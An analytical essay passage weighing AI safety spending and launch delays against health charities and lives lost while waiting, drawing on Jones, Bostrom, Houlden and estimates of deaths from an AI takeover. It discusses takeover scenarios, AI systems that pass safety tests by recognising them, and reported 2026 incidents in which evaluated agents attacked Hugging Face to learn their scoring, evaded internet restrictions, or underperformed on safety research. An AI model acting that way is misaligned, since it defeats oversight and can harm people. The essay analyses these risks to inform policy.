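Passing a cost-benefit test is much easier than ranking first among ways to spend money. Even on their cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley's programme saves an American life for about 2.2 million dollars, which is cheap by the standards of American regulation, but a donor willing to help people in any country can save lives for far less.

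Some charities that prevent malaria save a life for about $5,000, so a billion dollars would save about 200,000 people. A billion dollars spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.0024 percentage points, or one chance in 41,000, to save as many of the 8.2 billion people now alive.

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made an early estimate of what such spending could achieve. He considered extinction from all causes and counted only the years of life that living people would lose. There were 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left, so extinction would destroy 247 billion years of life. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century and supposed that a billion dollars a year would reduce it to 0.99%.

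Lewis's model put the cost of saving a year of life at between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. He concluded that this was good value compared with extra healthcare in rich countries, but probably not the best use of money. If a malaria charity saves a child who then lives another 60 years, each year costs only about $80.

Other assumptions give very different results. A commenter on the forum version of Lewis's post supposed that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that a billion dollars of safety research would remove a hundredth of that risk. Saving a life would then cost $125, compared with $3,000 to $7,000 or more through a malaria charity.

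The table converts these assumptions to a common measure. It counts lives anywhere in the world and ignores discounting.

| Source of the assumption | Fall in risk per billion dollars, in percentage points | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, main case | 0.00001 | $1.1 million |
| Lewis | 0.00013 | $100,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, minimum | 0.00025 | $80,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | 0.00125 | $16,000 |
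| Malaria charity, for comparison | 0.0024 | $5,000 |
| Forum commenter | 0.1 | $125 |

Only Jones and the commenter estimate the risk from AI alone, and none of these figures is based on measurements of what safety research has achieved. The highest cost is nearly 9,000 times the lowest. The malaria charity is the better choice under every figure except the commenter's, but a government that valued every life in the world at 10 million dollars would find the spending worthwhile at each of these costs.

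For AI safety to match the charity, a billion dollars must lower the risk of extinction by 0.0024 percentage points. If a billion dollars removes a hundredth of the risk, as the commenter supposes, AI safety does better than the charity whenever the risk is above 0.24%. If it removes only a ten-thousandth, which is roughly what Lewis's figures imply, the risk must be above 24%.

Counting near generations makes less difference than one might expect. Extinction today would also prevent the 13 billion births expected over the next century. Giving each of those people full weight would multiply the benefit of preventing extinction by about 2.6, and the required reduction would fall from 0.0024 points to 0.0009. But the children and grandchildren that a child saved from malaria may go on to have should count too. A small child can expect more future descendants than the average living person,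 so including descendants might even favour the charity. Some parents have fewer children when more survive, which would weaken this effect.

The same is true of the very long lives that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. They make preventing extinction more valuable, but a child saved this year could also live for centuries if the launch goes well. If the launch carries a 20% risk of extinction, her chance of a long life is at most 80%, so she gains nearly as much as someone saved from extinction.

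Counting near generations therefore multiplies the value of AI safety by at most 2.6, while estimates of what a billion dollars achieves differ by a factor of thousands. Someone who gives little weight to remote generations has to decide the ranking mainly on factual estimates like these. Counting remote generations can settle the ranking, because even 1.3 trillion future people would multiply the value of preventing extinction by about 160, and there might be far more. Saving one child does not usually determine whether those people will exist, so its value does not grow in the same way.

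### The sceptics' case

Thorstad's objection to longtermism, that a high continuing risk leaves little future to save, has less force against a case that counts no births beyond the next century, because that case doesn't depend on a longer future. Even a 1% yearly risk from other causes would leave people now alive with most of their remaining years.

Sceptics can make a stronger case by disputing the probability. If the chance that AI will kill everyone is 1 in 10,000, a billion dollars would have to remove about a quarter of the risk to match the malaria charity. People who think that current methods won't lead to superintelligence, or that a hostile system would fail to kill everyone, may find even 1 in 10,000 too high. The survey of researchers does little to persuade them, because its respondents had no past cases to show how often such forecasts are right.

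They can also doubt that the money would help. Researchers can test bed nets by comparing villages that have them with villages that don't, but nobody can observe whether a research grant lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 41,000. Some safety research might increase the danger, perhaps by making AI systems more useful and so speeding up their development. Suppose a billion-dollar programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000, which is slightly less than the 1 in 41,000 needed to match the charity.

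Supporters of AI safety can answer that the expected benefit may be high even if success is unlikely. Someone who gives the commenter's estimate a 1 in 40 chance of being right, and otherwise expects the money to achieve nothing, should still rate AI safety as equal to the charity. The sceptic will reply that it is easy to assign a 1 in 40 chance to a figure nobody can check, and that a donor who picks the cause with the highest estimate will often pick the one whose estimate has the largest error.

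Both have a point, and neither the probabilities nor the effects of research are known well enough to settle the matter. On present evidence, the interests of near generations support a substantial AI safety programme in a rich country if the risk is at least a few per cent, or if there are cheap and promising projects to fund. They do not clearly support giving AI priority over the best health charities. Someone can reasonably rank AI first on these grounds, but only if they accept that a billion dollars would achieve more than Lewis or Shulman and Thornley assumed.

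### Paying with money and paying with time

Jones recommends large sacrifices for safety even if only the living count, while Bostrom uses the interests of the same people to argue against long delays. The two positions are compatible because spending on safety takes some of people's income, whereas a delay would let some of them die if AI would have saved them.

The value of a statistical life, taken here as 10 million dollars, lets us compare the cost of delay with the cost of spending. If an immediate launch would save the 0.76% of people who will otherwise die in the next year, a year's delay costs an average of 76,000 dollars per person. Spending 1% of American GDP for a year costs about 850 dollars per person, so the delay is about 90 times as expensive.

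To break even, a year's delay must therefore lower the risk by 0.76 percentage points, while spending 1% of GDP for a year must lower it by only about 0.0085 points. A reduction of 0.1 points, worth 10,000 dollars to each person, would easily justify the spending but not the delay.

Bostrom's hopes for life after launch even strengthen the case for spending to prevent a failed launch. If a successful one would let people live for 1,400 years, their lives would be worth far more than the 10 million dollars at which agencies value an ordinary life, and people should be willing to pay more to avoid losing them. The same hopes do much less to justify delay, because people who die while waiting lose those centuries too.

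Spending on safety research can also shorten the wait for AI. In Bostrom's timing model, with today's death rate, a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best launch date is about 20 years away, when the risk is 6.1%. If extra funding doubled the rate of progress to 20%, the best launch date would be less than 13 years away, at a risk of about 3%. About 9% of people now alive would die before the launch, instead of 14%. People who want AI soon therefore have as much reason to fund safety research as people who want to wait.

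In practice, it may be hard to make AI safer without delaying it. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how AI is developed, and Jones's slides list slowing down among the possible safety measures. But the model in the 2025 paper takes the growth of income from AI as given, so it doesn't count deaths caused by a later launch. It can support spending on safety but can't show that a slowdown is worthwhile. Jones comes closer to that question in his 2024 paper, where he asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the benefits of AI.

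Many safety rules would cost money and cause delays. Suppose a compulsory test costs the United States 10 billion dollars and delays a launch by one month. The money comes to about 30 dollars per American, which reducing the risk by 0.0003 percentage points would justify. To justify the delay as well, the test must reduce the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, roughly 200 times as much.

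## What the living stand to gain and lose

A month's delay leads to deaths only if the AI would have prevented them. An AI that made people much richer but no healthier would give the living little reason to hurry, because by waiting they would lose some income but no years of life.

### What extra income is worth

Before he turned to safety spending, Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for what AI might bring them. He treats higher income and longer life separately and gets very different answers for the two. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), but the figures here come from the working paper.

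In his first model, society can run an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People choose how many years to run it before switching it off for good. Their choice depends on v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. He puts v at about 6 for Americans, since a life worth $10 million with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

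Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% in every later year. It also brings a 1% chance of losing all those years, each worth six times its consumption, so the expected loss is 6%. At first the gamble is worthwhile. But as people get richer they would give up more consumption to stay alive, so v rises, and they should stop when

v = g / δ

where g is the growth that the AI provides and δ is the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, they stop when v reaches 10.

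How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If γ is 2, satisfaction has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, the satisfaction from a year of life is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. It is 6 now, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold. The ceiling is 7, a sixth more than today. Because extra income adds so little satisfaction, people would give up much more of it to stay alive. This makes v, which equals 7c − 1 when γ is 2, rise far faster than when γ is 1.

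With γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk. At 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't run it at all at any of these values, because v already exceeds g/δ. Jones made up both risk figures as illustrations, and switching from one to the other can change the result from 40 years to none, so the exact results deserve little weight.

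He also points out that poor people should be more willing to gamble. Under his formula, with γ at 2 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, someone living on 8,000 dollars a year, a fifth of the American average, should want to run the AI for about 21 years and accept a total risk of 19%. This assumes the growth reaches her, which is far from certain.

### Why longer life changes the answer

In Jones's second model, which is closer to a launch, society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adoption carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. The annual death rate either stays at 1% or falls to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that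 people should accept in each case.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or more, wealth justifies very little risk. Going from 10% growth to infinite consumption adds barely two percentage points to the acceptable risk, while halving the death rate adds about 24 points.

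Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Both change the chance of being alive, so the falling value of extra income doesn't affect the comparison. Each year further into the future counts for 1% less because of discounting and another 1% less because people may have died by then, so a lifetime is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years at present value. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Giving up a certain 50 years for a chance of 67 breaks even at a 25% risk of extinction, before counting any extra income.

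Even modest medical progress matters a great deal. With γ at 2, Jones's formula implies that cutting the death rate by a tenth, with no extra growth, would justify a 5.2% risk. That is slightly more than the 4.9% justified by raising growth from 2% to 10% for ever. If AI brought the same faster growth and also cut mortality to 0.07% a year, the level in Bostrom's models, the acceptable risk would be about 50%.

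Jones adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, including people born later. But births affect his formula only by offsetting the discount rate, so the same cut-offs hold for someone who counts only people alive today and discounts their future at 1% a year.

Giving more weight to later generations lowers the acceptable risk from AI if AI does nothing for health, but can raise it if AI extends lives. Jones lowers the discount rate until the future counts almost in full. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% if it halves the death rate. It rises because every future generation would enjoy the longer lives, and because the population would grow faster for ever as births continue and fewer people die. In a simpler example without that population growth, the same number of people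 are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. A utilitarian who doesn't discount should then accept a risk of up to 50%.

This apparent longtermist case for launching depends on the choice being now or never. In the model, if people decline AI, every later generation dies at today's rate. Bostrom's 2003 argument compared launching now with launching later, and later generations still get the longer lives if the launch is delayed. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling and only then apply a calculation like his.

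### Adding ordinary growth and safety progress

Jones's first model has no growth once the AI is off, which makes switching it off look worse than it is. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post written for effective altruists, Houlden (2024) assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year without AI. With γ just above 1, a 1% yearly risk and 10% growth from AI, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another case it falls to zero. The change matters less at higher values of γ, where people would run the AI only briefly anyway.

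Houlden then adds a six-month pause for safety work. The AI now provides 30% growth, and the pause lowers its yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%. He finds a benefit only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. In his other cases, the pause does slight harm because it postpones the growth.

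A pause may not be harmful when γ is 2. With a 2% discount rate, people in Houlden's model should run the AI for only about two and a half years, which makes the future about 1% better. Waiting six months loses a hundredth of that gain. If the pause cuts the yearly risk by a tenth, it lowers extinction risk by about a quarter of a percentage point, for a net benefit of roughly 0.2%. Houlden also tried to find the best length of pause, but in August 2025 he noted that the code for that table contained an error and that the corrected results favor pausing in some cases.

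In Houlden's analysis, a pause delays extra income but doesn't cause anyone to die of old age whom AI would have saved. People with a γ of 2 or 3 can easily do without that income in the meantime. The objection to waiting becomes serious only if AI would also have kept people alive.

### How much depends on life extension

Bostrom's break-even risk for launching now rather than never depends heavily on how many years AI adds to the average 40 remaining:

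| Years that AI adds to the remaining 40 | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 5 | 11% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 1,360 | 97% |

How much the living lose by waiting also depends on how far AI would extend their lives. If a successful launch gives people 1,400 years, someone who dies the year before it loses about as much as someone killed by a failed launch. If it adds only 20 years, the person who dies waiting loses those 20, but the person killed by the launch loses 60, because she would have had 40 without AI. With 0.76% of the living dying each year, a one-year delay would then break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.25 percentage points, compared with about 0.76 in the 1,400-year case.

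Both models assume how long people could live, which is one of the most important facts in dispute. Jones chose a halved death rate to show what would follow. Bostrom says that superintelligence could cure all diseases and return the old to "full youthful vigor", and cites his own 2014 book, a 1999 work by Robert Freitas and a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. These are arguments about what future technology could do. No trial has yet shown that a treatment can lower old people's death rates to those of the young, which a life expectancy of 1,400 years would require.

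AI already helps with parts of medicine. Jones mentions protein folding, drug discovery and reading medical images. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, claims that doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI alone. But better diagnoses and promising molecules are still far from lowering the death rate, because someone has to show that a treatment works and get it to billions of people.

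### Clinical trials

Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, since many medical advances must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to spread around the world. Yet in his models the death rate drops on the day of a successful launch of superintelligence. A superintelligence might shorten the trials by predicting their results, but people would have to trust the predictions.

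Some trials could be fairly quick. Suppose a drug halves the death rate of 80-year-olds, 4.6% of whom would otherwise die within a year. If 2,000 people took it and 2,000 took a placebo, about 90 people on the drug and 180 on the placebo would die in two years, a clear result. In the same trial with 40-year-olds, about four people on the drug and eight on the placebo would die, and chance could easily produce that difference. Researchers would need some 45,000 people in each group to see as many deaths as among the 80-year-olds. A two-year trial also can't show that a treatment stays safe for decades, which matters far more to someone of 40 than to someone of 80.

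If the cures took ten years after launch to reach everyone, about 7% of people now alive would die in the meantime, at today's death rate. In Bostrom's timing model, this delay hardly changes the best launch date, because launching a year earlier still brings the cures a year earlier. For old people, the delay is a reason to hurry. An 80-year-old who must wait ten years for treatment needs that wait to begin before her risk of dying climbs to that of a 90-year-old. Her launch threshold rises from 30% to nearly 56%, and at a 50% risk she should want to launch now instead of in three years. But this holds only if she expects treatment to give her centuries of life, and on average fewer than half of people her age live to 90.

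### Narrower AI

People might not need superintelligence to get much of the medical benefit. Developers could build systems that can design drugs or plan trials but can't run a company or write their own successors. Bostrom allows that a breakthrough against ageing might come from AI of this kind, from a specialised use of a more powerful system that nobody fully deploys, or from medical research without AI. He thinks this is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

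In the simplest case, if narrower AI prevents a quarter of the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, a year's delay has to lower the risk by 0.57 percentage points instead of 0.76. If it prevents half of them, the launch threshold for the living falls from 6.1% to 2.8%, assuming today's death rate and 10% yearly safety progress. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait then grows from 20 years to 27.

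The improvement can affect the decision before it arrives. In Bostrom's example, age-related decline is expected to fall by 90% within five years. A fifty-year wait would then involve about as many deaths as nine and a half years do at present, because the first five years would be at the current rate and the other 45 at a tenth of it.

Better medicine from narrower AI lowers the acceptable risk from superintelligence much more in Jones's model than in Bostrom's go/no-go comparison. In Jones's model, with γ at 2, an AI that brings 10% growth and halves the death rate justifies a 29% risk. If narrower AI has already halved the death rate and superintelligence would add only the growth, the acceptable risk drops to about 4%. Bostrom expects superintelligence to offer far more than ordinary medicine, so raising remaining life from 40 years to 60 lowers his break-even risk only from 97% to 96%.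 Someone who expects 1,400 years of life from superintelligence should therefore treat better medicine as a reason to launch later, but not as a substitute.

One reason to doubt that narrower AI would make waiting much less harmful is that it could also kill people. Tools for designing drugs, for example, could help someone design a disease. Bostrom lists new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones and a major war among the dangers of systems close to superintelligence. He thinks a sudden change in the death rate around that time is more likely to be a rise than a fall.

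Ageing may also be too broad a problem for a narrow tool. It affects every organ, and a system able to understand all of it, plan years of experiments and interpret the results might have most of the abilities that make superintelligence dangerous. This is less of a worry for particular diseases, such as a single type of cancer. But curing one disease adds less to an old person's life than one might hope, because another usually follows soon.

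### How many people an AI takeover would kill

The models for the living treat a failed launch as certain death for everyone. Yudkowsky's collaborator Nate Soares defends that assumption in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could use the energy stored in living things, and even if it left them alone, the Earth would freeze once it began collecting all the sun's light. People would also be a threat because they might build another superintelligence, and killing them could be easier than watching them.

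Horses, whose numbers collapsed after the car arrived, are a favourite example in this debate. Soares says that horses have survived past their usefulness because some people like them. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, another page on the book's website, adds that horses would have done worse still if people had been able to buy artificial ones that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride. An AI that enjoyed human company could likewise build something it enjoyed more. *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that an AI that wanted interesting things around it could also find more interesting uses for the matter people are made of.

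Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under Soares's post that an AI takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but that the chance is closer to 50% than 99%. He argues that an AI would give up very little by sparing humanity. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month, and he guesses that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about 100 dollars a year. People spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, so an AI that even faintly preferred to keep humans alive would probably do so.

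In his view, people are more likely to die because killing them is useful at the time. A fairly weak AI might need to kill or threaten large numbers of people to win. AIs fighting one another might be unable to spare even a few days, although an AI with no rivals could. Or an AI might have a goal incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written by Ryan Greenblatt for that AI safety organisation, puts numbers on these possibilities. If misaligned AI takes over, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, and gives a 25% chance of complete extinction. He arrives at this in steps:

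| Cause of death, given a takeover | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% | 30% of people die on average |
| AI actively wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| Killing helps AI to take or keep power | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The estimate in the last row assumes that industry has not already killed everyone. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them a little or because someone else, possibly an alien civilisation, would reward it for doing so. He puts the chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough at roughly one in five. The AI might be unwilling to accept a short delay, might be racing other AIs, or might never act on such a low priority.

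Most of the argument depends on that 85%. One commenter accepted the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10% to 15%, which would make extinction from industrial expansion alone at least 85% likely. Soares thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a more hopeful forum post, suggests that training on human writing might give AIs about as much concern for people as people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which few would want to see die out.

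An AI might not spare people even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. A billionth of the reachable universe could still contain an entire galaxy, and an AI that always valued one more galaxy as highly as the last might not give it up to satisfy a slight preference for sparing people. Christiano's argument works best if AIs, like people, have many small wishes and value each addition less as they get more of something. Nobody knows whether they would, but Soares's confidence is justified only if they almost certainly won't, and that seems harder to defend than an intermediate probability.

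Surviving might also be less pleasant than it sounds. Greenblatt counts people as alive if they live in a shelter after an AI has boiled the oceans, or if it has turned them into computer copies with their consent. He counts them as dead if an AI rewires their brains against their will so that they become very different people.

### What survival is worth on each weighting

Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements about these numbers shouldn't usually change what anyone does, because a takeover would leave humanity without power and probably make the future much worse whether 25% or 90% of people died. Christiano likewise says that the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and that he also cares about humanity building a flourishing civilisation. Soares admits he has thought little about who might survive, because he mostly cares about making the future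 of the universe wonderful.

One commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If the claim that everyone would almost certainly die is false, making it could frighten people into supporting a cause whose real aim they don't share. Soares doubted that people would be so concerned with themselves if they thought about it.

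For someone who counts only the living, the best time to wait before launching AI can depend heavily on how many people a takeover would kill. Suppose survivors of a takeover would get the same long and healthy lives as people would after a successful launch. With today's death rate, a 50% starting risk of takeover and 10% yearly safety progress, the best wait is 19 years if a takeover would kill 90% of people, a little over 13 if it would kill half, and about seven if it would kill a quarter.

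An AI that spares people may still not extend their lives. If survivors live only their ordinary 40 remaining years, they lose 97% of the 1,400 years they might have had. Even if half of humanity survived on those terms, the best delay before launching the AI would be almost as long as if everyone died. Surviving for an ordinary lifespan matters more to people who discount the distant future. At a 3% discount rate, 40 more years of life are worth more than half as much as 1,400.

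How much human survival would reduce the loss for near generations depends mainly on how well the AI would treat the children and grandchildren who could still be born. A grandmother who wants her family to continue may find some comfort in survival, but less if her descendants would have to live in a shelter.

For those who give most weight to remote generations, it may make almost no difference whether an AI takeover kills everyone or nobody. If AI kept the galaxies and left people a billionth of the resources, humanity would have lost nearly everything that Bostrom counted in 2003. With a background extinction hazard of 0.1%, the best delay would be about 38 years in either case, unless the AIs' own civilisation had value.

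This changes if longtermists have a modest distant future in mind. The 1.3 trillion people who might be born on Earth over the next ten thousand years would need only a tiny share of an AI's resources. If the AI let them live well, a takeover would be a far smaller loss than extinction. The loss would be mostly of freedom, and longtermists would have to say how much worse a good life is when nobody can ever choose a different one.

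## What a delay would buy

The case for waiting depends on how quickly waiting makes AI safer, no matter whose lives count. The timing formulas use a constant rate of safety progress, r. Real progress would probably be uneven, and it matters a great deal whether it is fastest before or after someone builds a system that could be launched.

### Before and after the system exists

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. During Phase 1, nobody has built the system yet. Researchers can develop theory and study weaker AI, but they don't know which algorithms the final system will use, so he assumes moderate progress.

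Phase 2 begins when the system is ready and lasts for as long as its developers hold it back. They can examine the actual system, run it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year. By then researchers will have solved the easier problems, so he expects progress to fall back to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years and then become very slow.

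He tries eight scenarios, in which Phase 1 lasts between zero and 20 years. The best pause in Phase 2 often lasts months or a few years. In one scenario with a 50% risk, for example, he finds that it lasts 1.3 years.

In an invented example, a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and safety work cuts that risk by 10% a year until the system is ready in four years, when the risk is 33%. The first three months of Phase 2 halve it, and the following year removes another 40% of what remains, leaving just under 10%. After that, safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year for five years, then by 1% a year.

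At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, people alive today should launch as soon as the fast progress ends, after a pause of 15 months. At the actual rate of 0.76%, they should wait until the risk falls to 6.1%, a pause of nearly six years. People who care mainly about distant generations, and who put the background extinction hazard at 0.1% a year, should wait a little over six years. They would wait longer if progress continued at 10% a year, but it slows to 1%. At that rate, further waiting is worthwhile for them only while the risk is above 9%, and it is already below 6%.

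With constant progress, the best dates for the living and for remote generations were 18 years apart. Here they are about six months apart, because further safety work stops being useful before the two groups' interests diverge much.

### Whether to hurry through Phase 1

Bostrom also lets people choose how long Phase 1 lasts. In many of his scenarios, they should speed it up. In one result, a system that would normally take five years to build launches 1.3 years from now. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

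Hurrying helps because it leaves time for the burst of progress. In the invented example, suppose people insist on launching in five and a quarter years. If the system is ready after four years, they can study it for 15 months and launch at a 10% risk. If it is ready only on launch day, the risk is 29%.

People who can wait longer have less reason to hurry. The next table compares a 15-month pause when the system is ready in four years with the same pause when it is ready in ten.

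| | Ready in 4 years | Ready in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 9.8% | 5.2% |
| Chance that a person now alive sees a successful launch, at a 2.5% death rate | 79% | 72% |
| The same, at a 0.76% death rate | 87% | 87% |
| Humanity's chance of a long future, at a 0.1% background hazard | 90% | 94% |

At the actual death rate, launching six years sooner would bring people alive today almost no benefit and would harm distant generations. This result depends on early safety work being useful. If that work cut the risk by only 1% a year, a person alive today would have an 82% chance of seeing a successful launch on the faster route and a 79% chance on the slower one.

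All of this assumes the pause happens. If developers launch as soon as the system is ready, the faster route carries a 33% risk and the slower one 17%. At the actual death rate, people alive today then have a 65% chance of seeing a successful launch on the faster route and a 77% chance on the slower one.

Bostrom thinks a late pause may be easier to bring about than a change in the length of Phase 1, which depends mostly on technical difficulty and competition. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, disagrees. He accepts that an early pause would be hard to negotiate and enforce, but expects one at human level to be harder. That seems likely if several companies are close to finishing, because a finished system would be worth far more than an unfinished one, and a pause would require each company to leave its system unused while its rivals caught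 up. The case for hurrying is therefore strongest for a developer whose lead is secure enough that it can stop without being overtaken.

### Safety tests

Bostrom's testing model replaces a launch date chosen in advance with a policy for deciding whether to launch or keep working after any series of test results. Unlike a fixed date, the policy takes account of what researchers learn while they wait.

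At the start of Phase 2, the developers don't know how dangerous the system is. The risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing each test equals the risk at that moment.

After the first one-fifth cut in risk, the seven possible risks average 40%. Passing a test lowers that estimate to 24%, while failing raises it to 64%. Further tests soon expose a very dangerous system but are much less informative about a moderately dangerous one. If the risk stayed constant, a system with an 80% risk would pass five tests in a row about once in 3,000 attempts. One with a 20% risk would do so a third of the time, and one with a 10% risk 59% of the time.

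In Bostrom's results, the best policy usually leads to a launch within a year or two, unless the system was initially very dangerous. Testing always improves the expected outcome, by letting a safe system launch sooner or by holding back a dangerous one. The improvement looks small in percentage terms, partly because he assumes infrequent and rather insensitive tests.

The more doubtful assumption is that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. A system that could recognise a test, and had a reason to behave well during it, might pass however dangerous it was. Developers would then learn nothing from a pass, and those who trusted the results would launch too soon.

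### Evidence on the rate of safety progress

Nobody has measured r. Researchers can count the failures they find and fix in today's models, but they can't observe how much each fix lowers the chance that a future launch kills everyone. Bostrom uses rates from no progress to 90% a year or more to map the possibilities, and he calls some of them perhaps unrealistically extreme.

The best delay for people alive today depends heavily on the missing number, the rate at which safety work reduces the risk from AI. With a 50% risk and today's death rate, the best delay is about 20 years if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, and less than six years if it removes half each year.

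The best reason to expect a high rate of safety progress is that AI may do much of the research itself. If automated researchers can find and correct alignment failures, where a model pursues something its makers didn't intend, thousands of copies could work on the problem at once. The burst of progress in Bostrom's Phase 2 relies partly on such help.

So far there is better evidence that AI speeds up AI development in general than that it speeds up safety research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic in 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Safety research is often not well specified.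 It is much harder to check whether a model has the right goals than whether a program passes its tests. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was underperforming on safety research tasks.

If AI speeds up the building of systems but not safety research, Phase 1 gets shorter and leaves less time for that research. In the invented example, having the system ready in two years instead of four raises the risk at that point from 33% to 40%.

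Researchers may also find it harder to tell whether they are making progress. One way to check a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this works only while that reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer. If newer models reason in ways that people can't read, or write down less of what drives their behaviour, researchers lose one of their best means of spotting a dangerous plan. Even if the risk fell, people would have less reason to believe it had.

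The incidents of summer 2026 are a more direct warning about tests. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although their developers had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Their attack casts doubt on Bostrom's testing model, in which the system does nothing to influence its own results.

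Such incidents reveal failures while people can still fix them, and they can lead companies to spend more on safety, so they don't show that r is low. Anthropic has since moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal software vulnerabilities. But these figures measure effort, and much of it protects models from theft, which is a different problem from making them safe to launch.

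On this evidence, a rate of 10% a year is a reasonable guess for illustration, but so is 3% or 30%.

### The delays of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for "an extra year or two" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An open letter on the same theme also favored slowing down without stopping for good. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that one signatory, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction or worse at around 40%.

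Companies' actual delays have been much shorter. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. By 19 November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released new models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

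On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better security and alignment and was not responding to an incident. If it isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer. Smaller research projects continue, so the delay to Anthropic's overall progress is probably less than six weeks.

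Outsiders must rely on Anthropic's word for much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The author accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that the products on sale arrived on schedule.

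Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. These waits resemble Bostrom's Phase 2 on a small scale, since researchers can study each model before it helps build the next.

The table shows how much each delay would have to reduce risk to break even when only living people count, assuming that it postpones launch by its full length. The last two columns show how much it would reduce risk from a starting level of 20%. All figures are in percentage points.

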